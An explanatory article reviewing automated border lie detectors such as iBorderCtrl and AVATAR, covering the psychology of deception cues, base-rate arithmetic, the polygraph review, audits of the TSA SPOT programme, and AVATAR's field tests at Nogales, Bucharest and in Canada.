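# AI lie detectors at borders: iBorderCtrl, AVATAR and the dispute over their scientific basis

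## What a border lie detector claims to measure

An automated border lie detector questions a traveller, records their face, eyes or voice as they answer, and gives border officials a score for how likely the answers are to be deceptive. Governments have funded and tested these machines since about 2010. The two best known are AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time), an interview kiosk from the University of Arizona, and iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Their developers present them as an aid for guards who have very little time. Many psychologists and journalists have called the idea pseudoscience.

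A traveller typically faces a camera and a screen showing an avatar interviewer, an animated or still picture of an officer. The avatar asks who the traveller is, whom they are going to see, and whether their suitcase holds anything on a list of prohibited items. While the traveller talks, software measures features such as blinks, head movements and reddening of the face, and computes a score for each answer. A border guard sees the result beside the identity and document checks and decides whether to let the traveller through or ask more questions. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) describes iBorderCtrl as a decision aid of this kind. Its lie detector, the Automatic Deception Detection System (ADDS), worked alongside a separate risk assessment tool, and the stated aim was to speed up land crossings for people from outside the EU.

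According to the handbook chapter *Unobtrusive Deception Detection*, which argues that guards need such technology, most officers at a congested US or EU crossing have less than 20 seconds to make a first judgement of a passenger's credibility. The older polygraph records pulse, breathing and skin conductance during questioning for an examiner to read. It needs sensors on the body and an interview of three to five hours, which is too long for a border queue. A camera needs no sensors on the body, and an avatar interviewer asks everyone the same questions in the same manner, which removes the variation that human interviewers introduce.

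### The chain from a lie to a score

*Unobtrusive Deception Detection* defines deception as a message whose sender intends it to create a false belief. Neither a person nor a camera can observe that intention directly, so the score depends on a chain of inferences. Lying has to put the traveller into a distinctive mental state, such as fear or mental effort. That state has to show on the face, in the eyes or in the voice. A sensor has to pick up the sign, and software has to tell it apart from everything else that a face or a voice does. Finally, the lie has to be relevant to a risk to the border. If any of these steps fails, the score is useless for its purpose.

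Bodily arousal is an imperfect sign of lying, and the same chapter, though sympathetic to the technology, lists several reasons why. White lies, evasions and lies that an authority has approved may leave the liar calm. Approved lies are also a problem for laboratory research, because experimenters approve nearly all the lies that people tell there. People can mask what they feel. Truth tellers become agitated too, for example when someone accuses them or when an official questions them, as at passport control. The signs may be so faint and brief that the instrument misses them or measures at the wrong moment.

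Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik recount the history of voice stress analysis, an earlier technology that was supposed to detect lies from the sound of speech. In experiments, one such program caught only 15 percent of deceptive subjects on average. The UK Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million on a three-year trial of a voice product and concluded that it was not useful.

The link between lying and danger gets the least attention. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that many lie detection proposals assume that lying predicts guilt. They also note that iBorderCtrl did not specify what a traveller who gave false information might intend. A man who lies about visiting a lover threatens nobody. A perfect lie detector would let through a courier who does not know that someone has hidden drugs in her bag, because she is telling the truth when she denies carrying any.

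### Fear, effort and the face

Most claims that lies show on the face go back to the American psychologist Paul Ekman. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, summarise the theory of high-stakes, strongly emotional lies that Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1969. Such a liar has to hide both the feelings that the lie is meant to cover and the guilt, anxiety or shame that comes from lying. Some of this escapes control and "leaks" into behaviour. Ekman and Friesen expected the most leakage in the legs and feet, less in the hands and least in the face, because people watch one another's faces and so learn to control their own. Machines that film little besides the face therefore record the part of the body where the theory predicts the least leakage.

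Ekman's later answer to this difficulty was the micro-expression, in which a concealed emotion still flashes across the face for a fraction of a second before the person suppresses it. Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Deception Detection from Videos*, put the duration at less than half a second. They cite some studies in which trained people coded micro-expressions by hand and detected lies accurately from them. But they also report that micro-expressions occur in honest reactions as well as deceptive ones, that stress or anxiety can cause them, and that they are too rare and variable to be of much practical use. For use outside the laboratory, software for spotting them also needs to work at 30 to 60 frames a second, rather than the 100 to 200 of laboratory recordings. Ekman himself stressed in 2001 that no sign of deceit is foolproof and that observers easily misread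 another person's habits.

The rival account attributes the signs of lying to mental effort rather than fear. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and monitor the performance, while an honest person mostly has to remember. *Unobtrusive Deception Detection* lists the expected signs: more "ums" and slips, slower answers, fewer gestures, an averted gaze and a change in blinking, since people blink when they withdraw attention from the outside world. A 2006 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Sporer and Schwandt supported the prediction for liars who had not prepared. At a border, however, a smuggler has had the whole journey to rehearse, and an honest visitor may be struggling with a foreign language or trying to recall the name of a hotel.

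Other theorists doubt that lying is necessarily frightening or difficult. DePaulo, the psychologist who wrote the 2006 review with Bond, had long argued that lies are a routine part of social life, that people feel little guilt about them, and that repeating a familiar lie can take less effort than telling the exact truth. In this view, honest people also try to make a good impression, and they differ only slightly from liars. Buller and Burgoon proposed that liars watch for suspicion during a conversation and correct their behaviour until they resemble truth tellers.

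Together, these accounts predict almost any behaviour from a liar. Fear may make a liar fidget or freeze. The effort of lying should stop the hands moving, and an attempt at self-control should make the whole body stiff, although moderate self-control can look like poise. *Unobtrusive Deception Detection* illustrates the problem with one person who swivels in the chair and another who sits rigid. If both restlessness and stillness count as signs of lying, a programmer cannot write a fixed rule and has to hope to find a pattern in data.

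### Reading a movement, an emotion and a lie

The phrase "the computer reads your face" can refer to three separate operations. Expression recognition detects which facial muscles have moved. Emotion recognition infers an emotion from that movement. Deception detection classifies the person's answer as truthful or deceptive. Software that does one of these well may not do the next one well.

Measuring facial movement is the easiest step. Researchers describe it using a standard catalogue of "action units", each produced by particular muscles, such as raising the cheeks, lowering the brows or pulling up the corners of the lips. Inferring emotion from these movements is less reliable. Dinges and colleagues write that for many everyday images nobody can reliably assign exactly one basic emotion, so many systems estimate only how pleasant and how intense the feeling seems. Psychologists have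 since disputed this middle step itself.

The same researchers ran a small test of the last step. They measured cheek and mouth movements in recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth, looking for a false smile, which according to folk wisdom and some theory moves the mouth but not the cheeks. The relation between the two movements differed between people and between collections of recordings, but not between lies and truths, so the smile gave no information about honesty even though the software could measure it.

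A detector can also produce a score without relying on any theory of fear or effort. Its developers record people they know to be lying or telling the truth, label each stretch of video "truthful" or "deceptive", and have a machine learning program find the combination of movements that best separates the two. This approach works only if liars and truth tellers really move differently, and if they differ in the same way at the border as in the recordings.

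### What people can detect, and what there is to detect

Bond and DePaulo measured how well people tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They collected 206 documents dated 1941 to 2005, 73 of them unpublished, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 people. In a typical experiment, about 41 judges watched one short recording from each of 16 strangers. Half of the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

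Human judges of lies and truths were right 54 percent of the time on average. Among the 292 groups of judges who gave plain lie-or-truth verdicts, the best averaged 73 percent and the worst 31, and fewer than one group in seven got above 60. After accounting for chance, accuracy varied little between studies. Judges recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. They did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see, which counts against a method that relies on silent video. People who badly wanted to be believed also looked more deceptive. Bond and DePaulo suggest this is because a worried speaker resembles the popular image of a tormented liar, even when telling the truth. Experts with professional experience also score near chance.

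Developers often cite this result as the reason for building machines. Whether it is a good reason depends on why people fail. If they look at the wrong cues, a machine could look at the right ones, but if there is very little to see, a machine has the same problem. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested the two explanations with four meta-analyses. The first compared 66 behaviours with judges' verdicts in 153 samples and found that people most strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence. Together, the four analyses indicated that judges fail mainly because the cues to lying are weak. People mention averted eyes and fidgeting when asked how they spot a liar, but their verdicts follow the more reliable cues fairly well.

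In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues studied the behaviour itself in the largest survey of cues to deception up to that time. They pooled 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues in speech, voice, face and body differ between liars and truth tellers, an average of about eight estimates per cue. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, they concluded that most of the cues are unreliable.

A developer can reasonably point out that a program can, in principle, combine many weak cues instead of depending on any one. Dinges and colleagues found that combining kinds of measurement did help, but the gains they describe are modest. On a public set of recordings in which 35 people described photographs honestly or falsely, an earlier team had reached 55 percent with video alone, 57 percent with eye movements alone, and 60 percent with all contact-free measurements combined.

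### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe a screening test better than "percent correct", which leaves out most of what matters. Sensitivity is the share of liars whom the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of truthful people whom it flags. Neither depends on how many liars there are. The base rate is the share of the screened population that is lying. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are lying, which is what a guard needs to know when the test flags someone.

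A hypothetical machine with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent screens 1,000 travellers, 10 of whom are lying.

| | Lying | Truthful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Passed | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The machine catches eight of the ten liars. It also stops 99 honest people, so the positive predictive value is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5 percent. In general:

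positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a laboratory where half of 1,000 volunteers lie, the same machine flags 400 liars and 50 truth tellers, so 89 percent of its flags are right. In the first setting, it classified about 90 percent of travellers correctly, but a machine that cleared everyone would have classified about 99 percent correctly.

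A human judge's verdict of "lie" also becomes less reliable when fewer people are lying. In studies with equal numbers of lies and truths, Bond and DePaulo found that such verdicts were right 56 percent of the time. If one traveller in a hundred were lying and judges identified lies and truths at their usual rates, about one "lie" verdict in eighty would be right.

### The polygraph as a precedent

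The most thorough official review of a lie detector before the border trials was the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), in which a committee of US scientists examined whether the polygraph could screen government employees for spies. The committee found 57 studies good enough to use. Laboratory studies provided 52 sets of data covering 3,099 examinations, and field studies provided seven sets covering 582 tests from real criminal cases.

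The committee summarized each data set with an accuracy index, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truth teller, not the percentage of correct verdicts. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. At settings where about 10 percent of truthful people failed the test, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 percent in one study to 100 percent in another, and the committee could not explain most of the variation.

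*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by the US National Research Council, concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident perform "well above chance, though well below perfection". That is better than unaided human judges do, and it is evidence against the claim that bodily signals carry no information about lying. However, the committee declined to extend this conclusion to screening. All the studies dealt with particular events, typically a mock crime, and in most of them around half of the examinees were guilty. In screening, examiners have to ask general questions to which an honest person may not know the right answer, and almost everyone they test is innocent.

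The committee also expected the published figures to overstate the polygraph's accuracy, even in criminal cases. Medical tests regularly perform worse in everyday practice than in their first trials, which involve clear-cut cases and expert staff. In the field studies of the polygraph, examiners often knew the evidence before they began. The National Research Council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak". Proponents dispute this. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), an update of the review, reports their argument that newer research shows the most common form of the test to be at least 90 percent accurate.

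Even an accurate polygraph would be poor at screening a group that contains few spies. The National Research Council considered 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was higher than realistic. If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. If they make the threshold strict enough to cut the false alarms to 39, eight of the ten spies pass. Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better second test for people who test positive, and polygraph examiners do not. Border guards are somewhat better off because they can search a suitcase for drugs, but no search can establish what a visitor intends to do next month.

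Two of the committee's findings apply to cameras as much as to skin sensors. Fear of being judged deceptive produces the same bodily responses in honest people as in liars, and the committee found some evidence that truthful people respond this way when they belong to a stigmatised group or when others already believe they are guilty. The committee also looked at alternatives that used the face, voice or brain. Some seemed promising, but none had outperformed the polygraph.

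### Testing on people the machine has never seen

Modern detectors replace the examiner with a program that learns from examples, which introduces a source of error the polygraph did not have. The program is usually a neural network, which can fit almost any relation between inputs and labels if it is large enough. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite experiments in which networks learned random labels by memorising all the examples. A high score on the training recordings is therefore no evidence that the program can detect anything.

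Researchers guard against this by keeping some recordings back for the test. With video of people, how they choose those recordings is decisive. Suppose 15 volunteers lie throughout their interviews and 15 tell the truth, and the developers cut each interview into 1,000 slices. If they shuffle the 30,000 slices and hold back a tenth, every face in the test also appears in the training material. The network can then score almost perfectly by matching each face to its label, without having learned anything about lying. Such a network would do no better than chance at a border, where every face is new.

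The remedy is to train the system on 29 of the 30 volunteers, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each person has been tested. This usually lowers the score, and it makes clear that the sample is 30 people, not 30,000 slices. A reported accuracy, such as the roughly three in four for ADDS, means little unless the reader knows which kind of test produced it and how many people were tested.

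Testing a detector on new people recorded in the same laboratory is still easier than testing it at a border. Dinges and colleagues used five collections of recordings, including courtroom testimony, a television guessing game and their own dice experiment, and also tested programs trained on one collection against another. The facial and eye movements that accompanied lying changed with the setting, and they concluded that a detector needs training data from the situation where it will be used. A border detector would therefore need recordings of real travellers and reliable knowledge of which of them lied. Polygraph researchers who studied criminal cases could at least use confessions and physical evidence to establish who had lied, but a traveller who lies about the purpose of a trip and gets through leaves no evidence that the machine was wrong.

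## Behaviour screening and the AVATAR kiosk, 2007 to 2019

Before AVATAR and iBorderCtrl, the United States tried the same idea with human observers. In fiscal year 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, began posting officers at 42 airports to watch passengers in the queue and score them against a list of suspicious behaviours. It called the programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). TSA had run a pilot at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but it tested only whether officers could carry out the procedure, not whether the procedure identified dangerous people.

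The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised this omission in 2010. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) puts the cost of SPOT at about $900 million between 2007 and 2012. Annual spending rose from $21 million in the first year to around $200 million from 2010 onwards, and staff accounted for nearly four-fifths of spending. By 2012, about 3,000 behaviour detection officers worked at 176 airports.

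### How SPOT scored passengers

TSA trained the officers to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like. They worked in pairs, and the agency estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger. Officers gave passengers points for signs in their behaviour and appearance, and sent anyone whose total reached a threshold to "referral screening". There, officers searched the person and their bags, checked their travel documents and made casual conversation while looking for further signs. The screening took 13 minutes on average. If the total reached a second threshold, or if the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police, who could release, question or arrest the passenger.

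Under the procedure, officers were to look for departures from what was normal at that checkpoint at that time, which left much to their judgement. Of 25 officers whom GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Among 2,199 officers at 49 airports, referrals ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers took part in no referrals in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation in referral rates than experience or performance scores did. TSA suggested that airports differ in their passengers, airlines and how readily their police respond, but it could not supply the data the auditors needed to check this.

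At those 49 airports, officers made about 61,000 SPOT referrals in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. They passed 8,700 of these passengers on to the police, who arrested 365, so 99.4 percent of referrals did not lead to an arrest. The database listed the reasons for arrest as forged documents, illegal immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". Terrorism was not listed, although TSA's strategic plan said that the programme must be dedicated to finding people who intend harm or are connected to terrorist networks.

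Arrests for other offences are weak evidence that officers could recognise a terrorist. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, objected in 2008 that studies of behaviour detection wrongly counted finding drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success in finding terrorists. TSA officials said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies for investigation of possible terrorist ties, but that TSA rarely, if ever, learned the outcomes.

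### The 2011 validation study

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, hired a contractor in 2007 to test whether the scoring worked. The resulting study, published in April 2011, compared 23,265 passengers whom officers at 43 airports had selected by SPOT's rules with 71,589 whom they had selected at random. Passengers counted as high-risk if they carried forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or if the police arrested them. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes the contractor counted.

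The two groups were treated differently, which makes this large advantage less impressive. The officers knew which passengers they had picked for their behaviour and which they had picked at random, so they may have searched the random group less thoroughly. The points system also favoured SPOT, which explains part of the gap in arrests. Passengers selected for suspicious behaviour entered referral screening with enough points to have crossed the first threshold, while random passengers entered with few or none. Both needed the same total to be referred to the police, and only referred passengers could be arrested.

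Every randomly selected passenger whom police arrested had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants, public intoxication and disorderly conduct. Noticing that a passenger is drunk does not show that an officer can detect hidden intentions. The objection about police referrals does not apply to the results for forged documents and prohibited items, since officers could find these themselves, but the objection that officers knew whom they were searching still applies.

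GAO found further problems in how airports carried out the comparison. The contractor had proposed a sample of 143 airports, but local officials decided whether their airports would take part. The airports collected 61 percent of the random data but only 33 percent of the SPOT data between July and September 2010, so differences in who was travelling could have distorted the results. Officers at one airport chose passengers by calling out numbers that seemed random to them, such as "seven" for the seventh passenger. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check their procedures, and made nine of those visits in the last two months of the comparison.

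A second part of the study examined 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010, and the contractor reported that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with high-risk outcomes. When the auditors repeated the analysis with the full set of referrals, they found 18 signs that were associated with at least one high-risk outcome, but also 20 that were more common among passengers without one. They gave little weight to either result because the database accepted only eight behaviours for each passenger and they considered the records too unreliable to show whether the signs worked.

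DHS rejected the auditors' recommendation to limit spending until it had valid evidence. It argued that the published research on deception had little to do with airports, and that it had favourable research of its own which it could not publish for security reasons. It also said that SPOT officers were not trying to identify liars, but looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress and sent people who showed them for a closer search. The auditors replied that the published research included high-stakes cases, such as a police interview with an accused murderer, and that they had read the unpublished material DHS gave them, including a classified review.

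DHS had a fair point that students lying in a laboratory differ from passengers at a checkpoint. A good airport study would address this, but the one GAO cites does not strengthen the case for SPOT. Researchers in another country compared passengers selected by a similar programme with passengers selected at random, and found that security officials followed up more often on those selected for their behaviour. But the two groups also looked different. When the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who matched them in physical attributes, the difference in follow-up disappeared. The sample was small, but the researchers concluded that the first result was due more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

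### From 94 signs to 36

In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and hired a contractor to search the literature for support. It then gave 178 sources to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Another 21 discussed research but presented none of their own. Of the 20 original studies, five fell short of accepted standards and 12 did not address the signs for which TSA had cited them.

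That left three studies, which supported eight of the 36 signs on the revised list. The list included the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. After ten years of use, TSA could not produce a sound study supporting the other 28 signs, though this does not prove that they are worthless.

TSA ended the separate programme around the close of fiscal year 2017 and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer. According to GAO, TSA moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million to ordinary passenger screening, and its officials named the 2013 recommendation as one of several reasons for the cuts. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that screeners trained in behaviour detection continued to use it, largely in support of dog teams, and that supervisors' checklists did not include monitoring for racial profiling, which had been a subject of complaints for years.

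### How AVATAR questions and scores a traveller

SPOT's failure left open whether machines could do better. Software could in principle combine movement, voice and facial expression, and would not tire. In 2013 the auditors described research on automated technologies and on particular interview techniques, such as asking unexpected questions, as more promising but still at an early stage.

AVATAR is a kiosk that combines an interview with automated measurement. The National Center for Border Security and Immigration, known as BORDERS, developed it at the University of Arizona with DHS money. Jay Nunamaker, the centre's director, and Aaron Elkins, who later moved to San Diego State University, were the project's leading figures. An animated face asks the questions while cameras, microphones and an eye tracker record the traveller. Later descriptions add motion and pressure sensors. In San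 Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018), Elkins says the system can tell when people are curling their toes.

SPOT officers compared a passenger with the other people at the checkpoint. AVATAR compares each answer with the same person's other behaviour. It asks some innocuous questions to learn how the traveller normally sounds and moves, then looks for answers that depart from this baseline. A common way to put such departures on one scale is:

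standardised deviation = (measurement − the person's average) ÷ the person's usual variation

Suppose a man's voice has an average pitch of 120 hertz and usually varies by about 5. An answer at 135 hertz is above his average by three times his usual variation. A woman who averages 200 hertz and varies by 15 would have to reach 245 for the same score. The method removes lasting differences between people, so it should not flag a traveller just for being nervous throughout the interview.

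Comparing a traveller's answers with a baseline does not remove differences between questions. An honest person may react more strongly to a question about illegal drugs than to one about a home address, and the comparison will include that difference. A question that is hard to understand can have the same effect. The kiosk also makes many comparisons for each traveller, which raises the probability of a false flag by chance. If each honest answer had a 5 percent probability of triggering a flag, and the answers varied independently, an honest person who answered 20 questions would have a 64 percent probability of at least one flag.

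The software uses the measurements to give the officer a colour for each answer. In the version that Nunamaker's team took to the Mexican border, green meant no unusual features, orange (later changed to yellow) meant one, and red meant more than one. The officer could see the questions, answers and colours on a tablet and decide which topics to raise again. The developers hoped that one officer could eventually supervise four to eight kiosks, letting low-risk people through and questioning the rest.

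### Laboratory tests with mock crimes

To measure how often such flags are right, researchers have to know who is lying. In a mock-crime experiment, they know because they have told some volunteers to commit a pretend offence and conceal it, and others to do nothing wrong. The kiosk then interviews everyone.

*Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection* (Elkins, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind, which tested whether the sensor signals could separate guilty volunteers from innocent ones. The researchers also measured electrical activity in the skin, as polygraph examiners do, and this confirmed arousal during interviews with the animated agent. The result answers one doubt about the method, that people might stay calm because they are talking to a machine. It does not show that lying causes the arousal, since an innocent person may also find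 an interrogation by a kiosk exciting or unpleasant.

The developers' overall claim was more modest than much of the later publicity. According to Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use*, they put the success rate at 60 to 75 percent and said the system was consistently more accurate than people. The lower figure is only six percentage points above the 54 percent that Bond and DePaulo found for unaided judges, though the higher one would be a real improvement, at least in a laboratory.

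A single success rate does not show how many honest people the machine wrongly flags. Suppose that half of the volunteers lie. A machine that catches 90 percent of the liars and wrongly flags 40 percent of the truth tellers is right 75 percent of the time. A second machine that catches 60 percent of the liars and wrongly flags 10 percent of the truth tellers is also right 75 percent of the time, but the first flags four times as many honest people.

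### The field tests at Nogales

AVATAR was first used with real applicants at the border crossing in Nogales, Arizona, for SENTRI, a US scheme that gives pre-approved travellers from Mexico a faster lane. Applicants fill in an online form, officials check the applicants against criminal, customs, immigration and terrorism databases, and those who pass come in for an interview. An officer spends about 20 minutes on each person, asking 20 standard questions and taking fingerprints and a photograph. US Customs and Border Protection had too few staff to meet demand, so it had a practical reason to automate the questions.

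*Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, gives a detailed and fairly candid account of the tests. The researchers had six weeks to prepare, one kiosk and a room in a working office. After 37 trial runs with research staff, they interviewed applicants who volunteered, in two rounds.

| | December 2011 to January 2012 | August 2012 |
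|---|---|---|
| Completed interviews | 134 | 124 |
| US citizens | 93 | 79 |
| Mexican citizens | 22 | 38 |
| Languages | English | English and Spanish |
| Green answers | 66% | 61% |
| Orange or yellow answers | 31% | 35% |
| Red answers | 3% | 4% |

The version at Nogales was much simpler than the full design. The team assessed risk using only features of the voice, because these were the easiest to build in and had worked in earlier research. The kiosk had an eye tracker, but using it would have required applicants of similar height or a screen that moved up and down. The software recognised only three words, "yes", "no" and "repeat", to keep speech recognition manageable, so the team turned open questions into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant had ever used another name, had listed all recent addresses or had ever broken US customs law.

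The kiosk had difficulty recognising even three words. According to field notes from the first round, it mistook "yes" for "no" or the reverse many times. It sometimes registered background noise as an answer, and it could interpret "That's a good question" as a yes or a no. The software initially ended the interview after a disqualifying answer, so a misheard word could cut off an honest applicant. The researchers changed this for the second round. Recognition was generally better in that round, but one woman had to repeat herself nearly a dozen times before the researchers gave up on her interview.

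Some questions confused people for reasons unrelated to honesty. A Mexican citizen stopped to ask whether the United States counted as a foreign country. Women who had taken a new surname when they married did not know how to answer the question about other names. One applicant's wife whispered help to him, and the system recorded his responses as slow. Such confusion may well alter a person's voice, and a personal baseline does not correct for it.

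#### What the flags showed

The software flagged more than a third of answers. In the second round, 124 applicants gave 1,577 answers, and the software marked about 617 of them yellow or red, roughly five per applicant. The average in the first round was about the same. In one interview the kiosk marked 16 of 21 responses as suspicious. The applicants had already passed a background check, and officers normally rejected few at the interview stage. Unless most applicants lied several times, most of the flags must have been on honest answers.

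Nunamaker and colleagues left the evaluation of the risk flags to later studies, citing short preparation time, lack of space and limited funding. Their original proposal had promised to analyse the kiosk's "performance and accuracy" and outlined a wider roll-out within two years if the results were good enough.

More time would not by itself have solved the problem, because calculating a false positive rate requires knowing which answers were true, and the researchers could not get that from the kiosk or the officer. Database checks can expose some lies about addresses or convictions, but officials had already run those checks and removed the people who failed them, so the researchers would have had few known liars from whom to estimate the share the kiosk caught.

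The team tested for bias and found no statistically significant difference in the colours given to US and Mexican citizens, or to people who chose English and people who chose Spanish. They concluded that the risk scores had no cultural bias. However, the result shows only that the machine flagged the groups at similar rates, and a program that assigned colours at random would pass the same test. To find out whether the machine wrongly flags one group more often than another, researchers would again need to know who told the truth.

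#### What the trial did establish

Nogales was a worthwhile trial of a prototype in a real office. The kiosk could conduct an interview, most applicants completed it, and nobody in the first round refused. Reactions ranged from "cool" to "creepy", and one man wanted the avatar to be sterner. The researchers gave the avatar a shirt and tie for the second round after some officials asked for it to look more professional. They also learned that the kiosk needed an adjustable screen, better microphones and perhaps a separate room for each machine.

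The notes on the officers are less encouraging. The officers had received no formal training on the system, and some did not know that the tablet application existed. One thought the label "voice quality" referred to how well the microphone had picked up the answer. Others interviewed applicants before sending them to the kiosk, which doubled the work instead of reducing it and let the applicants rehearse their answers. Officers often told applicants how to respond. By the second round, observers had the impression that only the officer whose room contained the kiosk was making real use of it.

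The argument that a human officer will correct the machine's mistakes holds only if the officer understands what a flag means and has time to follow it up. With five flags per applicant, the officer would have to repeat much of the interview or start ignoring the colours. The Nogales officers did not really face this choice, because the kiosk's results did not affect whether an applicant joined the scheme.

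In an airport trial described by the World Economic Forum (2014), researchers knew which passengers were lying because they had recruited them. They gave each mock passenger a valid ticket, an itinerary and a false cover story a week in advance. The airline's database held matching records, so the passengers looked genuine to security staff. Each received £60 and was promised another £60 for getting through. Agents who looked for suspicious signs, broadly as SPOT officers did, caught 3 percent of them. Agents who used a rival method, Controlled Cognitive Engagement, which tests a passenger's story through conversation, caught 66 percent.

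Mock passengers in the airport trial did not face prison if they failed, so their fear may have been weaker than a smuggler's. But the researchers knew who was lying, the agents did not, and the liars were mixed in with ordinary travellers. The Nogales tests used ordinary travellers but included no known liars. The successful method in the airport trial also relied on what people said in reply to an agent's questions, whereas AVATAR at Nogales limited answers to yes or no and analysed how they sounded.

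Nunamaker's team nonetheless listed uses well beyond the fast lane: applications for citizenship, asylum and refugee status; visa decisions; and the hiring and reinvestigation of border staff. An asylum seeker has far more to lose than a commuter who wants a faster crossing, and may have good reason to be distressed by particular questions. The Nogales results do not show how the software would score such a person.

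### A week at Bucharest airport

In the next field test, from 9 to 13 December 2013, AVATAR interviewed arriving travellers as they entered Romanian passport control at Henri Coandă International Airport in Bucharest. Frontex, the EU's border agency, had worked with BORDERS since 2010 and sponsored and coordinated the test. The University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013) calls it the system's first field test in a European operational environment.

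The slide presentation *Automated Credibility Assessment for Border Security* shows a fourth prototype, developed with the kiosk manufacturer NCR, with an adjustable height and scanners for documents and biometric data. It lists the people interviewed in Bucharest as Romanians, citizens of other EU states and nationals of countries outside the EU. This group was broader than the pre-approved applicants at Nogales and closer to the mix of travellers that a working border system would screen.

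The avatar was to speak the traveller's language, ask visa questions specific to the traveller's country, and measure behaviour and physiology as well as the answers. Border guards would then receive a summary on a tablet. Guards, specialists in forged documents and human trafficking, researchers and students from a Romanian police academy were to take part and comment on the system. According to the University of Arizona announcement, the purpose was to see how people interact with the kiosk and how guards might use it.

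These are questions about usability, as at Nogales. A week of interviews with arriving passengers can show whether the queue moves and whether the software handles several languages, but checking whether the flags are correct requires someone to establish independently who lied.

### The Canadian experiment

The Canada Border Services Agency used a different design, in which volunteers pretended to smuggle. It ran the study with the two American universities, using money from a Canadian government safety and security programme. San Diego State University describes an experiment in which 82 volunteers went through a mock customs interview and half of them tried to smuggle a package of pretend drugs. The kiosk asked 17 questions about their journey and what they were carrying, and tracked their eyes, voices and bodies.

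As part of the test, the corners of the screen displayed icons for guns, other weapons, explosives and drugs. Eye tracking was the most effective way to find the liars, because the would-be smugglers avoided the drug icon in a distinctive way. This clue is more specific than general nervousness, because all the volunteers saw the same four icons but the drug icon had a special meaning for those carrying the package.

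The clue also depends on the border agency guessing in advance what a traveller might be hiding and putting a picture of it on the screen. A smuggler who knows about the method can practise looking at every corner, and a courier who does not know what is in her bag has no reason to avoid any of them. The method gives little help with a traveller who lies about the purpose of a visit, because no obvious picture represents an intention to work illegally.

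The experiment had about 41 people in each group, so it could give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a detector caught 75 percent of 41 liars, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points in either direction. Elkins himself cautioned that there is no "Pinocchio's nose" and that different measurements work better in different situations. In his view, a system has to combine them and allow for cultural differences in how people respond to questions.

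Accounts differ on when and where the experiment took place. The university says it was at an airport in Ottawa in 2017, while Privacy International dates the agency's test to 2016. *Lie detector technology tested by customs in Canada* (Norman, 2017) already reported in January 2017 that the agency had been helping to test the kiosk. The official account is a government report, *Design and evaluation of biometric-enabled interview assisting traveller screening technology* (Gorodnichy, 2018). Its abstract describes the exercise as a "mock-up experiment" at the border agency, so this was a simulation and not a trial on the travelling public.

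The Canadian project aimed to do more than test one product, and Gorodnichy also set out the limitations of manual behaviour screening, the difficulties of designing automated systems, and a framework for evaluating them. *Projects and publications supported by the DRDC Center for Security Science*, a list of research funded by the same Canadian defence body, gives the study's dates as 2015 to 2017 and marks it as finished.

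### From university project to product

By this time Elkins was looking for customers. In the January 2017 report he called AVATAR "fully ready for implementation" and said it could help catch fleeing criminals and potential terrorists. His university repeated the statement in April 2018 and added that no authority was yet using the kiosk officially and that tests were under way in several places, including Canada and Singapore. The Nogales team had asked for further field tests to find out how well the risk scores worked. The voice flags at Nogales and the eye movements of 82 volunteers could not show that the system would recognise a terrorist.

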